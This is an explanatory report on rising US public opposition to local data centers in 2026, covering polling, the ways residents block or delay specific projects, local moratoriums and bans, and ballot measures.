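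Growing distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the recent increase in opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in a survey ending in March to 61% in June and July, while views of AI hardly changed. Distrust of AI may still explain why opposition was already high in March. People who already disliked AI may also have learned only recently that a planning meeting is one of the few places where they can vote, or at least speak, against it.

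Some residents object because they think AI will destroy jobs or make a few companies too powerful. This objection isn't about local harm, so evidence about water or noise doesn't address it, and neither does a developer's offer of a quieter building or a larger tax payment.

### How many people are opposed?

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | Building AI data centers in their local area | 71% opposed |
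| University of Virginia | Published June 17 | More than 3,200 adults | A new data center in their local area to support AI | 65% opposed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% opposed |
| Pew Research Center | July 20–August 9 | 10,548 adults | A new data center in their area | 60% uncomfortable |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near their home | 75% opposed |
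| YouGov | August 28–31 | Adults | Data center construction in their community | Nearly two thirds opposed |
| Politico | October | Adults | Data centers within three miles of their home | 50% opposed |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 23 | Voters | Local data center construction | 57% opposed |

The Heatmap Pro result comes from TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), which also covers the Decision Desk poll that its title refers to. The last three rows come from YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), Politico's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

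About half or more of the respondents gave a negative answer in every poll, but the share depends heavily on how the pollster asked. Gallup found 71% opposed in March, while Annenberg's earlier survey, which ended that month, found 49%. Gallup's question named AI, which may have added some opponents. The answer options matter too. The University of Virginia offered "no opinion", which people who are unsure often choose. The lower figures for October and November therefore don't show that opposition had peaked in the summer.

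Changes within one series are more informative, and they all go the same way. In Politico's poll, opposition rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Pew asked the same questions in late January and again in the summer. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives these shares of adults who called data centers mostly bad:

| Mostly bad for | January | July–August | Increase |
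|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Opinion changed most on quality of life, where national evidence is thinnest, but it also became less favorable on jobs. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that in January 25% of people thought data centers were good for local jobs and 15% thought they were bad. By the summer the two views were about equally common.

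For comparison, 53% of respondents in the same March Gallup survey opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. People may be reacting partly to the many recent news stories about data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few Americans said they knew a lot about data centers.

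Developers have little reason to expect that an information campaign will be enough to win people over. In Pew's January survey, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, though some of that gap must come from opponents reading more about the subject.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

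Most Republicans and most Democrats oppose having a data center near them, but Democrats oppose it more strongly. The Verge Today's *AI data centers Gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) reports that Gallup found opposition among 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is wider for strong opposition (56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans).

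Republican and Democratic opponents give overlapping reasons. In the University of Virginia survey, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words that opponents in both parties used, though Democrats were much more likely to add "environment". Pew's January results, which cover all adults and not only opponents, show a similar pattern. Democrats' most common criticism was harm to the environment, at 50%, followed by home energy costs at 44%. Among Republicans, energy costs came narrowly first, at 33%, with the environment at 31%. Republican opponents are thus somewhat more likely to object first to electricity bills or effects on well water, and Democrats to climate effects and pollution, but the two groups can easily oppose the same project together.

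The difference between the parties comes largely from liberal Democrats. In January, 66% of them thought data centers were bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats, a share fairly close to that of Republicans.

Whether the issue is becoming more partisan depends on the measure. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more polarized over six months. But Republicans were also becoming more negative about data centers. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans who thought data centers harmed nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24% to 42% between Pew's two surveys, almost as large an increase as among all adults. By the summer, 54% of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable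 with a new data center in their area.

Half of rural residents now think data centers are bad for the environment, up from 32% in January. Developers plan to build most new data centers in rural areas, which mostly vote Republican, so many of the officials deciding on these projects are Republicans whose voters have turned against data centers.

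## How do residents stop or slow a particular project?

Residents usually stop a data center by persuading elected officials to refuse a rezoning, or by making a refusal look so likely that the developer withdraws. After a rezoning, they can still challenge permits, power lines and legal errors, but those challenges more often slow a project than end it. Residents have the least power where the zoning already allows the project, or where state law limits a town's right to refuse it.

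### Where opponents can act

| Stage | What opponents need | What the developer can do next | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Early news of the deal | Let the contract lapse and look elsewhere | Neither, or an early withdrawal |
| Planning commission hearing | A large turnout and objections based on land use | Revise the plan, ask for more time or go on to the elected board | Delay |
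| Elected board's vote on rezoning | A majority of the board | Sue, apply again later or move | Block, at least at that site |
| Permit | A rule that the plan breaks | Redesign or appeal | Delay |
| Power line or substation | Technical evidence against the need or the route | Work with the utility on another route, or generate power on site | Delay |
| Court | A legal error, the right to sue, money and a prompt filing | Appeal, or ask the board to vote again | Delay, sometimes a fatal one |

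The trackers don't publish success rates by stage, so the last column is a judgment based on individual cases.

A developer typically agrees to buy land only if the approvals come through, so dropping a project early costs little. Many developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. The secrecy keeps landowners from raising their prices, but it also keeps residents from organizing until the plan is well advanced. It can backfire once the plan is public, and Data Center Watch's September newsletter listed these agreements among the grievances behind calls for more disclosure.

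Residents can be very effective if they find out about a project early. In Lansing, Michigan, the developer Deep Green gave up after several weeks of public opposition, before the formal rezoning or permitting phase began, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026).

Permit disputes depend more on rules than on a project's popularity. In Henrico County, Virginia, staff assured the owner of a company called Centra in January 2025 that a site was suitable for a data center. In February 2026 the county's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled against the company (Henrico Citizen, *Henrico's Board of Zoning Appeals denies data center company's appeal*, 2026). Centra could still go to court or build the warehouses the county has already approved there.

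Opponents who lose the land-use vote can still contest the power lines a project needs. In the Alexandria case from Data Center Watch's first report, residents shifted their opposition to the project's substation and lines. State regulators generally ask whether customers need a line and whether its route is reasonable, so opponents need engineers and lawyers more than a crowd. They are probably more likely to get a line rerouted than rejected.

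### The Digital Gateway: a withdrawal after four years

The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia went through most of these stages. Compass and QTS planned up to 37 data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, totaling about 22 million square feet on 1,760 acres. County finance officials had estimated the potential investment at $24.7 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 05/01/2026* (2026).

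The developers had sales contracts with more than 90 property owners, including entire neighborhoods, according to Potomac Local's *Compass Drops Appeal on Digital Gateway*. The contracts dated from 2022. That November, the county changed its long-term plan to make room for data centers, and residents sued over the change and lost. A year after the change, the planning commission and county staff both recommended refusing the rezonings, but their recommendations weren't binding.

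The elected board scheduled its hearing for December 12, 2023. State law required two newspaper advertisements at least six days apart, and the county's own rules required at least five days between the second advertisement and the hearing. According to Judge Raphael (2026) in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley*, the county planned to advertise on November 28 and December 5, but its clerk missed The Washington Post's deadline for confirming the first advertisement. The county then advertised on December 2, 5 and 9, but no two of those dates satisfied both rules.

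When the hearing opened, one supervisor moved to postpone it until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed 5–3. The board's chair, Ann Wheeler, supported data centers and was about to leave office. Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of data centers, succeeded her in January, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). A postponement could easily have pushed the vote into Jefferson's term. The board approved the rezonings 4–3, with one abstention, after a 27-hour meeting.

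Two groups of residents sued within the 30 days that state law allows. One judge dismissed the first case in 2024, but another ruled for the second group in August 2025 and voided the rezonings. On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed that the rezonings had been invalid from the start. The county argued that some plaintiffs had known about the hearing and even spoken at it, but Judge Raphael wrote that residents could still enforce the advertising rules.

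The missed advertisement was decisive mainly because the lawsuits lasted until the politics had changed. A county can normally fix a notice error by advertising again and holding another vote, but by 2026 the Prince William board no longer wanted to defend the project, and it declined to appeal. Compass left in April. Its president blamed "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles", according to Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*. Data Center Watch also pointed to doubts about Virginia's tax breaks. QTS appealed alone, then withdrew its appeal on July 2, according to WTOP's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

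Compass withdrew in the second quarter. If Data Center Watch counted the whole project in that quarter, the project made up 36% of the $68 billion.

Five days after QTS withdrew, the same county board refused to rezone 1,940 acres just to the north for another huge complex. *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* (Wittenberg, 2026) cautions that activists may now face a game of "whack-a-mole" because developers still want access to the area's fiber-optic cables.

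### Hanover County: a denial by one vote

Tract, the company that withdrew the $14 billion project in Arizona, also wanted to build a data center campus on 430 acres in Hanover County, near Richmond, Virginia. The campus would have had a capacity of up to 900 MW by 2034, according to *Tract*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory. The planning commission put off its decision in February 2026, and Tract then asked for more time. On April 16 the commission voted 8–1 to recommend approval, according to WTVR's *Hanover Planning Commission recommends approval for new data center project* (2026).

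The elected supervisors overruled that advice on May 27 and rejected the project 4–3. *Hanover supervisors reject 430-acre data center campus* (Janney, 2026) reports that it would have used an average of 600,000 gallons of water a day, and up to 2 million at peak. The average is roughly the daily use of 2,000 homes, and the peak is that of nearly 7,000. Tract had promised to pay for water upgrades and carry out annual noise studies, according to WTVR's *Hanover Board of Supervisors denies controversial Mountain Road data center development*. The county would have collected an estimated $901 million in property taxes by 2044.

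Residents spoke against the project for roughly two hours before the vote. Supervisor Faye Prichard said that opposition from so many citizens was not "something I have the ability to ignore, because I work for you". She also worried about electricity bills and about relying too heavily on data centers for revenue, so the residents' opposition may not have decided her vote. But the margin was one vote, so it would have changed the outcome if it swayed even one supervisor.

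The refusal blocked one site but did not drive Tract out of the county, where it already has approval for a larger data center park at another location.

Janney and WTVR give tax estimates but not the total investment, so Data Center Watch's dollar total may leave the project out. The project would have cost around $9 billion at about $10 million per megawatt, a common rule of thumb for a data center without its chips.

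### Projects that ended before a vote

Earlier in the year, HHHunt, another developer in Hanover, sought a rezoning to put ten buildings on about 400 acres. The planning commission voted against the rezoning in January (WTVR's *Hanover Planning Commission votes to deny rezoning request for data center development* (2026)), and Virginia Business reported that the company then withdrew without waiting for the supervisors. A planning commission's vote is only advisory, but a developer can use it to judge whether the next hearing is worth pursuing.

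A developer who withdraws an application can also often refile sooner than if it had been denied, and without a denial on record. After a denial, many local codes require the applicant to wait, often for a year, before filing a similar request.

On June 23, officials in Citrus County, Florida, announced that an applicant had withdrawn a data center proposal, and they canceled the hearings. The county had already responded to the dispute with a moratorium on future projects, according to *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled* (Espy, 2026). Espy describes the debate as over "for now".

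A much smaller plan in Nottingham, New Hampshire, ended in late May, hours before a meeting that the town had moved to a larger venue because of the backlash. The plan would have reused existing structures and developed a four-acre building. The developer, who reported receiving death threats, told Business Insider (2026) that he would reassess the project.

Such withdrawals can merely delay a project. RadiusDC withdrew its request for the city of Raleigh, North Carolina, to annex a site beside a mobile home park, but in August it was still under contract to buy the land (ABC11's *Developer says southeast Raleigh data center plans still on track* (2026)). A tracker that listed the project as blocked in the summer might have had to reclassify it.

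Officials can also end a project without voting on it directly. Indian River State College led a plan for a 205-acre data center campus in Okeechobee County, Florida. More than 3,000 people signed a petition against it, and Governor Ron DeSantis's administration, which had provided $1.5 million, withdrew its support. In April, county commissioners amended the county's long-term plan to delete the land-use category that the project depended on. Data Center Watch described the project as effectively blocked. Its capacity was only 9 to 10 MW, about 1% of the Hanover campus's, but a tally would count each as one project.

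### Why Saline Township could not refuse

A refusal can also lead to a lawsuit. On May 21, officials in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, rejected a 1.9-million-square-foot data center on the grounds of a former state hospital. The developer plans to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Officials deny controversial 1.9 million square foot data center proposed for Pennhurst* (2026).

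In Saline Township, Michigan, a developer got a refusal reversed within weeks. Related Digital wanted to build a data center for Oracle and OpenAI on 250 acres of a 575-acre site in the township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. (Lichtenberg's article incorrectly describes this as a vote by residents.) Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later (Planet Detroit, 2025).

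Their case relied on a rule against exclusionary zoning. Under section 207 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), a zoning decision may not have the effect of "totally prohibiting" a land use in a township if there is a demonstrated need for it there or in the surrounding area. The rule doesn't apply if the use is unlawful or if the township has no appropriate location for it.

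Saline Township had an industrial zoning category that would have allowed a data center, but no land in that category. Related Digital's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township also couldn't just argue that its residents had no need for a data center, because need in the "surrounding area" counted too, and township attorney David Landry told residents that this might include all of Washtenaw County, The Sun Times News reported. A township with some land zoned industrial is in a stronger position, because refusing one site doesn't exclude data centers altogether.

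The township's lawyers also warned that the plaintiffs might ask for damages. They cited a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute, but said such judgments were rare. A judgment that size would have cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident. In early October the board voted 4–1 to settle. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, said people shouldn't take the vote as support for the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

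Because the board settled, no court decided whether its refusal had been illegal. The township might have won by showing that it had no appropriate site, since the project conflicted with its master plan and the treasurer had said emergency services weren't prepared. The case therefore doesn't establish that every Michigan township must accept a data center. But a small township may reasonably decide that it can't afford to test the question in court.

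In the settlement, Related Digital agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. It also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit and a ban on using water for cooling, and agreed not to expand. The payment is less than 0.1% of $16 billion, and one resident, Tim Bruneau, called it "probably a joke for them". Still, the township might have won none of these terms if it had fought the case and lost.

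Residents then tried other routes. The board had formally rezoned the land on January 14, 2026, but reversed that vote later in the month, explaining that the settlement already authorized the project. The reversal blocked a referendum, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). One resident asked the court for permission to challenge the settlement, arguing partly that the board had never voted publicly on its final wording (The Sun Times News, 2026). Planet Detroit reported that by the time of a court hearing on the settlement, the developers had paid the utility a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order.

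Construction of the data center in Saline Township, Michigan, went ahead despite the board's refusal. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) reports that work began only weeks after the refusal, while *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (Michigan Public, 2026) dates the groundbreaking to June 2026. Site work probably started well before the groundbreaking ceremony.

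The township did limit Oracle's tax break in a later dispute. Oracle asked for a 50% tax reduction for 12 years, based on a valuation of $43 billion. The board instead used the $4.8 billion figure in the settlement, which made the tax break much smaller. ClickOnDetroit had put the project's value at $7 billion in January, and Lichtenberg put it at $16 billion in May. A tracker could therefore choose among published values that differ by a factor of nine.

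### Why officials worry about losing office

A few hundred votes often decide small-town elections. Residents who expect to live beside a data center may vote on that issue alone, while those who would gain slightly from lower taxes rarely do. An official can therefore lose an election over a project that most voters don't feel strongly about.

Warrenton, Virginia, became the standard example. More than 500 people attended a 2023 town council meeting about Amazon's data center, and nearly 130 spoke against the project. According to Data Center Watch, every council member who had supported it lost re-election between 2023 and November 2024.

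The new council was made up entirely of opponents, but the town had already granted approvals, including staff approval of Amazon's site plan in April 2024. The pause of at least a year came from a court, in one of three lawsuits by a local group, Citizens for Fauquier County. Replacing officials works best when the new ones can still decide on the project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, the port authority's new board canceled the project only a month after the 2023 recall election.

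Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all the incumbents on the city council in April 2026 after a dispute over a proposed $6 billion data center. According to Data Center Watch, opponents campaigned largely on how secretly and quickly the city had handled the plan. The election didn't determine whether the data center would be built.

The same problem arises in Lyon Township, Michigan, where residents began an effort in the spring to recall all seven board members. They object to Project Flex, a plan for a 1.8-million-square-foot data center on about 172 acres, reportedly for Anthropic. The recall petition focuses on officials' pay rises, but its organizers acknowledge that it is tied to the data center. The land's industrial zoning already allowed the project, and officials say they have no legal power to overturn the planning commission's conditional approval, so removing the board might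 not stop construction.

The greater effect is probably on officials elsewhere, who would rather refuse a project than risk losing office too. This is hard to measure, because few politicians admit that such a fear decided their vote. Even Data Center Watch, which often stresses the electoral risk, wrote in September that there was limited evidence that data centers consistently decide elections.

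Officials don't always give in to opponents. In April, supervisors in Imperial County, California, approved a large data center campus even though opponents had gathered more than 3,400 signatures and begun a recall effort against the board's chair. Members of a construction union had filled the hearing room to support the project. Officials have less reason to fear opponents when organized voters also support a project.

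### How groups pass on tactics

Data Center Watch wrote in its first-quarter report that communities had "internalized an opposition playbook", and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) repeated the phrase. The tactics are familiar from other land-use disputes. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate company JLL, told Fortune that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs in seven or eight of his recent deals.

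New groups can learn these tactics from others. Most begin with neighbors on social media, where anyone can copy a petition or a list of questions for a hearing. Environmental and consumer groups told Fortune they receive daily calls from people who want help. In Northern Virginia, the Data Center Reform Coalition coordinates 41 organizations, so residents of one county can learn directly from those who have just fought a project in a neighboring county.

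Established organizations bring money, staff and lawyers, which matter most after a rezoning has passed. In the Digital Gateway case, homeowners brought one of the main lawsuits. The National Trust for Historic Preservation and the Piedmont Environmental Council were among the groups that joined a brief supporting them, and associations of builders and commercial property companies filed a brief for the other side.

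Opponents anywhere in Virginia can now use the court's published opinion to check the dates of a county's advertisements against the rules, and they have 30 days after the vote to sue. They still need standing, meaning that the project would harm them in particular, but Williams Mullen, a law firm, expects challengers to meet that test in many major land-use disputes. The firm also warns that courts can overturn even a very large approval because of mistakes over notice, timing or documents. County attorneys and developers can read the same opinion, so the error that defeated the Digital Gateway will probably become rarer.

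## Why are towns and counties restricting data centers before any is proposed?

Local governments act early mainly because their zoning codes often have no rules for data centers, and a developer who applies before the code changes may have a right to build under the old one. A moratorium stops new applications while officials write the missing rules. Aurora, Illinois, had no category for data centers, so for years it treated them as warehouses. Staff approved new ones by right, without a public hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). The dispute beside the Nashville Zoo began with a similar gap in the zoning rules.

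It's also politically easier to restrict something that nobody has proposed, because there is no landowner with a sales contract and no developer with a reason to sue. In August 2026, Independence County, Arkansas, which had no known project, unanimously passed a five-year moratorium. Little Rock and surrounding Pulaski County, where developers plan two major data centers, had been trying to pass one since May without success, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead* (2026). In one vote, Pulaski County's clerk announced that a one-year moratorium had passed, then found it had fallen short of the 10 votes needed from the 15 members of the county's governing body (Vrbin (2026), in *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds*). Party may matter as well, since Republicans control Independence County's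 governing body and Democrats control Pulaski's.

Nobody has a reliable national count of these measures. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban by August (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). That count is clearly too low, because a Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 in Georgia alone. Adhikari counted 632 places in September (*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, 2026) for GatherGov, a company that scans the records of local government meetings.

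The most detailed survey, *Moratorium Nation* by the legal researcher Bommarito (2026), lists 222 moratoriums in 30 states by late April. About 207 covered data centers, and the rest covered only other projects, such as solar farms or battery storage. Of those with a known date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. The list includes some moratoriums that were only proposed. Many responded to a specific project, so fewer were preemptive.

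### How a moratorium works

States have a general authority, known as the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. They pass part of this authority to local governments, mostly through zoning laws. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state has granted it. Under the opposite principle, home rule, a local government can act unless the state forbids it. Many states give home rule to cities but not to counties or townships.

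Thirteen states have laws that expressly allow moratoriums, usually with conditions. According to Bommarito, Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, therefore ended by-right approval instead, so each new project needs a special exception.

The median moratorium lasts a year. Hillsboro, Oregon, approved a 120-day moratorium (OPB, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*, 2026), while the longest in Bommarito's survey lasts ten years.

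A carefully written moratorium exempts data centers that are already operating, projects with permits, and applications that were nearly complete. Their owners have spent money relying on the old rules, so they have the strongest legal claims. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, left existing projects out of its 150-day pause. But 77% of the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed had no exemptions, and 59% didn't define what they prohibited.

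Some moratoriums cover only certain projects. Eagan, Minnesota, paused projects within 500 feet of homes if they would use more than 20 MW, according to MPR News' *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* (2026). Dane County, Wisconsin, set its threshold at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. Its moratorium doesn't apply in cities, villages or towns with their own zoning (IB Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*).

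Officials are supposed to use the pause to write permanent rules. North Carolina requires a local government to explain the problem and the alternatives it considered, list the approvals it is suspending, justify an end date and describe what it will do during the pause. In 1976, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid only if the government acts in good faith and proceeds promptly with its study.

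Officials may be considering a ban before they adopt a moratorium. Boulder County, Colorado, adopted a six-month moratorium so that staff could define data centers and decide where to permit them, but its commissioners had already expressed interest in prohibiting data centers in the areas they control, according to the county's *DC-26-0003*.

Opponents of a moratorium can argue that it is a "taking", a restriction on property so severe that the government must compensate the owner. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that pauses totaling 32 months near Lake Tahoe weren't automatically takings. Courts must weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The majority cautioned that moratoriums of more than a year deserve "special skepticism".

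Procedural mistakes are easier to prove. A court may void a moratorium if the government gave too little notice or, in some states, adopted it by resolution when the law required an ordinance.

In Texas, the main doubt is whether counties have the power to pause data center development. Hill County approved a one-year moratorium 3–2 in May, apparently the first by a Texas county (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Lakelander (2026) reported that one commissioner who voted no also wanted to stop data centers but didn't believe the moratorium was legal. In Hood County, two attempts at a moratorium failed after a state lawmaker warned commissioners that they were exceeding their authority. Developers sued the county twice, once after it rejected a concept plan and once after it put off a vote, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

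Governments can often extend a moratorium if they show progress. California law limits the first period to 45 days and the total to two years. Imperial County used this law on June 16 to freeze approvals for 45 days, and its new study committee is due to report in January (KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026)). The freeze could last until the report only if the supervisors extended it beyond July 31. DeKalb County, Georgia, has several times extended its July 2025 pause, which was originally 100 days. Repeated extensions are legally risky because they start to look like a permanent ban adopted without the usual procedure.

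### Bans and zoning rules

A permanent ban doesn't commit officials to any study, and a later board can still repeal it. In some states it is easier to challenge than a moratorium. Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning, which helped the developer in Saline Township, is aimed at total bans like this. An official in Daviess County, Kentucky, supported a moratorium but told a reporter, "I don't think you can outright ban a business" (Route Fifty's *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026)).

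Zoning rules let a developer build if the project meets certain conditions. A proposal in Montgomery County, Maryland, would confine data centers to industrial zones and require larger setbacks, clean energy and cooling with non-potable water, according to MoCo Monitor's *County Executive Orders 6-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026). Other codes limit noise at the property line or require fences and screening.

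Strict rules can have almost the same effect as a ban. If a county required a 1,000-foot setback on every side, a square 100-acre site would have room for a building only about 87 feet wide.

A moratorium can lead to a permanent ban on all data centers or only on those above a certain size. Marshall County, Indiana, replaced its moratorium with a permanent ban (GIANT fm). Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers above 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned those above 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

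Mason, Michigan, ended a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, when it adopted a new zoning district for data centers. Residents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak then collected 700 signatures to force a vote on it. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the council repealed the ordinance in March 2026. The mayor explained that a referendum would have suspended the rules for five months, but if the council repealed them, it could pass new ones at its next meeting.

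### Four places that acted without a proposal

Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centers on June 30, 2026. Under the original draft, it would have lasted 12 months and covered only data centers of 100 MW or more. After public comments, commissioners lowered the threshold to 1 MW, partly because a developer could have avoided the first version with a 99 MW project, according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (2026). The lower threshold is hard to evade, but it also covers data centers that use about 1% as much power as the campuses residents feared.

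Santa Fe County staff have to write standards on water, electricity, noise and waste heat, and report at least twice on their progress (Santa Fe County, 2026). Lisa Cacari Stone, a sponsor of the county's moratorium, described it as "prevention, not prohibition forever". Of the four places, Santa Fe County's plan is the closest to what courts look for.

Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year data center moratorium on June 16, after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior has no vote on that project. But according to IB Madison's *Superior is latest Wisconsin city to pass data center moratorium*, the city's zoning code didn't define data centers. That left Superior poorly prepared if a developer looked for land on the Wisconsin side. In August, nearby Carlton County, Minnesota, also approved a one-year moratorium (KAXE, 2026).

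Independence County's moratorium, which runs through 2031, is nearly twice as long as the pauses in *Tahoe-Sierra*. Officials cited the limited local water supply, but one member of the county's governing body, Brad Covington, told the Arkansas Advocate that a dispute over wind turbines had "absolutely" contributed. In October 2025, the county banned new turbines for three years. It then learned that a company had dozens of contracts that predated the ban, and officials didn't want to act too late again with data centers.

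Covington also said that residents didn't want or need a data center, which sounds more like a reason for a ban than for a study. A court might well be skeptical of a five-year pause justified that way, but with no developer in the county, there may be nobody to bring the case.

On September 8, the governing body of Woodford County, Kentucky, voted unanimously to ban data centers, landfills and large battery storage permanently, without first pausing them temporarily. It was the first Kentucky county to ban data centers, according to *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (Niemeyer, 2026). The county is small and has some of the state's most valuable horse farms. James Kay, who heads the county government, said that residents were universally opposed and that he didn't want rules that might leave loopholes for developers.

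Woodford County's cities also banned data centers (LEX 18's *Woodford County moves to ban data centers, citing farmland preservation*), so a developer can't avoid the county's ban by asking a city to annex a site. Kay suggested the county could reconsider if data centers became cleaner and less intrusive.

### What voters decided in 2026

Voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them.

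| Measure | Number | What it does or would have done |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Prohibits data centers: three in Ohio, one each in California and Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Prohibits only large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions |
| Moratorium | 3 | Pauses development for six months, all in Maine |
| Zoning | 2 | Creates zoning in parts of Adams County, Ohio, so data centers need suitably zoned land |
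| Voter approval | 2 | Requires a public vote on large projects in Grove City, Ohio, and at one site in Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantee | 1 | Makes developers who seek certain tax breaks in Perry, Ohio, provide guarantees |
| Advisory opposition | 2 | Has no legal force |
| **Defeated** | | |
| Rezoning | 4 | Would have allowed data centers on land in Wilmington, Ohio |
| Permitted use | 1 | Would have allowed data centers in an area of Boulder City, Nevada |
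| Negotiating terms | 1 | Would have upheld terms for talks with the company EdgeConneX in Ashville, Ohio |
| Advisory support | 7 | Would have had no legal force |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

Four of the 41 measures were in Wilmington and came from the rezoning for one proposed $6 billion data center, so the total overstates the number of separate disputes. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Nine of the measures on the winning side were only advisory.

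Opponents also choose where to petition, so residents of these towns may be more opposed than average. Still, the result roughly fits the national polls. If about 60% of people oppose a local data center, most towns will have a majority against one.

Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year, all in favor of limits. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require public approval for certain large tax districts, which cities use to finance development. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, backed California's first permanent ban on data centers. Early results showed the ban heading for an easy win (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more measures in December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

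In September, Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle and 10 that had failed to advance. By November 3, voters had decided 47. Some of the additional measures probably qualified after the September count, and Data Center Watch may have missed others because nobody keeps an official national list of local measures.

Some petitions never reach the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that a tax incentive for a data center wasn't subject to a referendum.

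### Did data centers decide races between candidates?

The ballot measures don't show whether candidates won or lost because of data centers, because someone can vote to ban data centers and choose a candidate for different reasons.

Data centers were a prominent issue in the midterms. In August, Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that opposition had changed the election landscape. Democrats then gained at least 262 state legislative seats, according to Bonatesta's early count. But the voters who called data centers important in NBC's exit poll leaned Democratic, and many would presumably have voted Democratic anyway.

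A better test would compare how a party's vote changed in towns with a disputed project and in similar towns without one. Local elections provide better evidence for now, because in places like Warrenton and Festus a data center dominated the campaign.

### Why these restrictions are missing from the count

Data Center Watch lists only projects that have been proposed, so the moratoriums in Santa Fe and Independence counties add nothing to its $68 billion total. They may still prove more restrictive than many of the refusals that total includes.

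A moratorium that exempts existing projects may not affect the total, even in a town where a project is in dispute, but one that covers a pending project could. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, adopted a one-year pause in June while a developer was proposing a 54,000-square-foot data center there (MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026)). If the pause applies to that project, a tracker could list the project as delayed.

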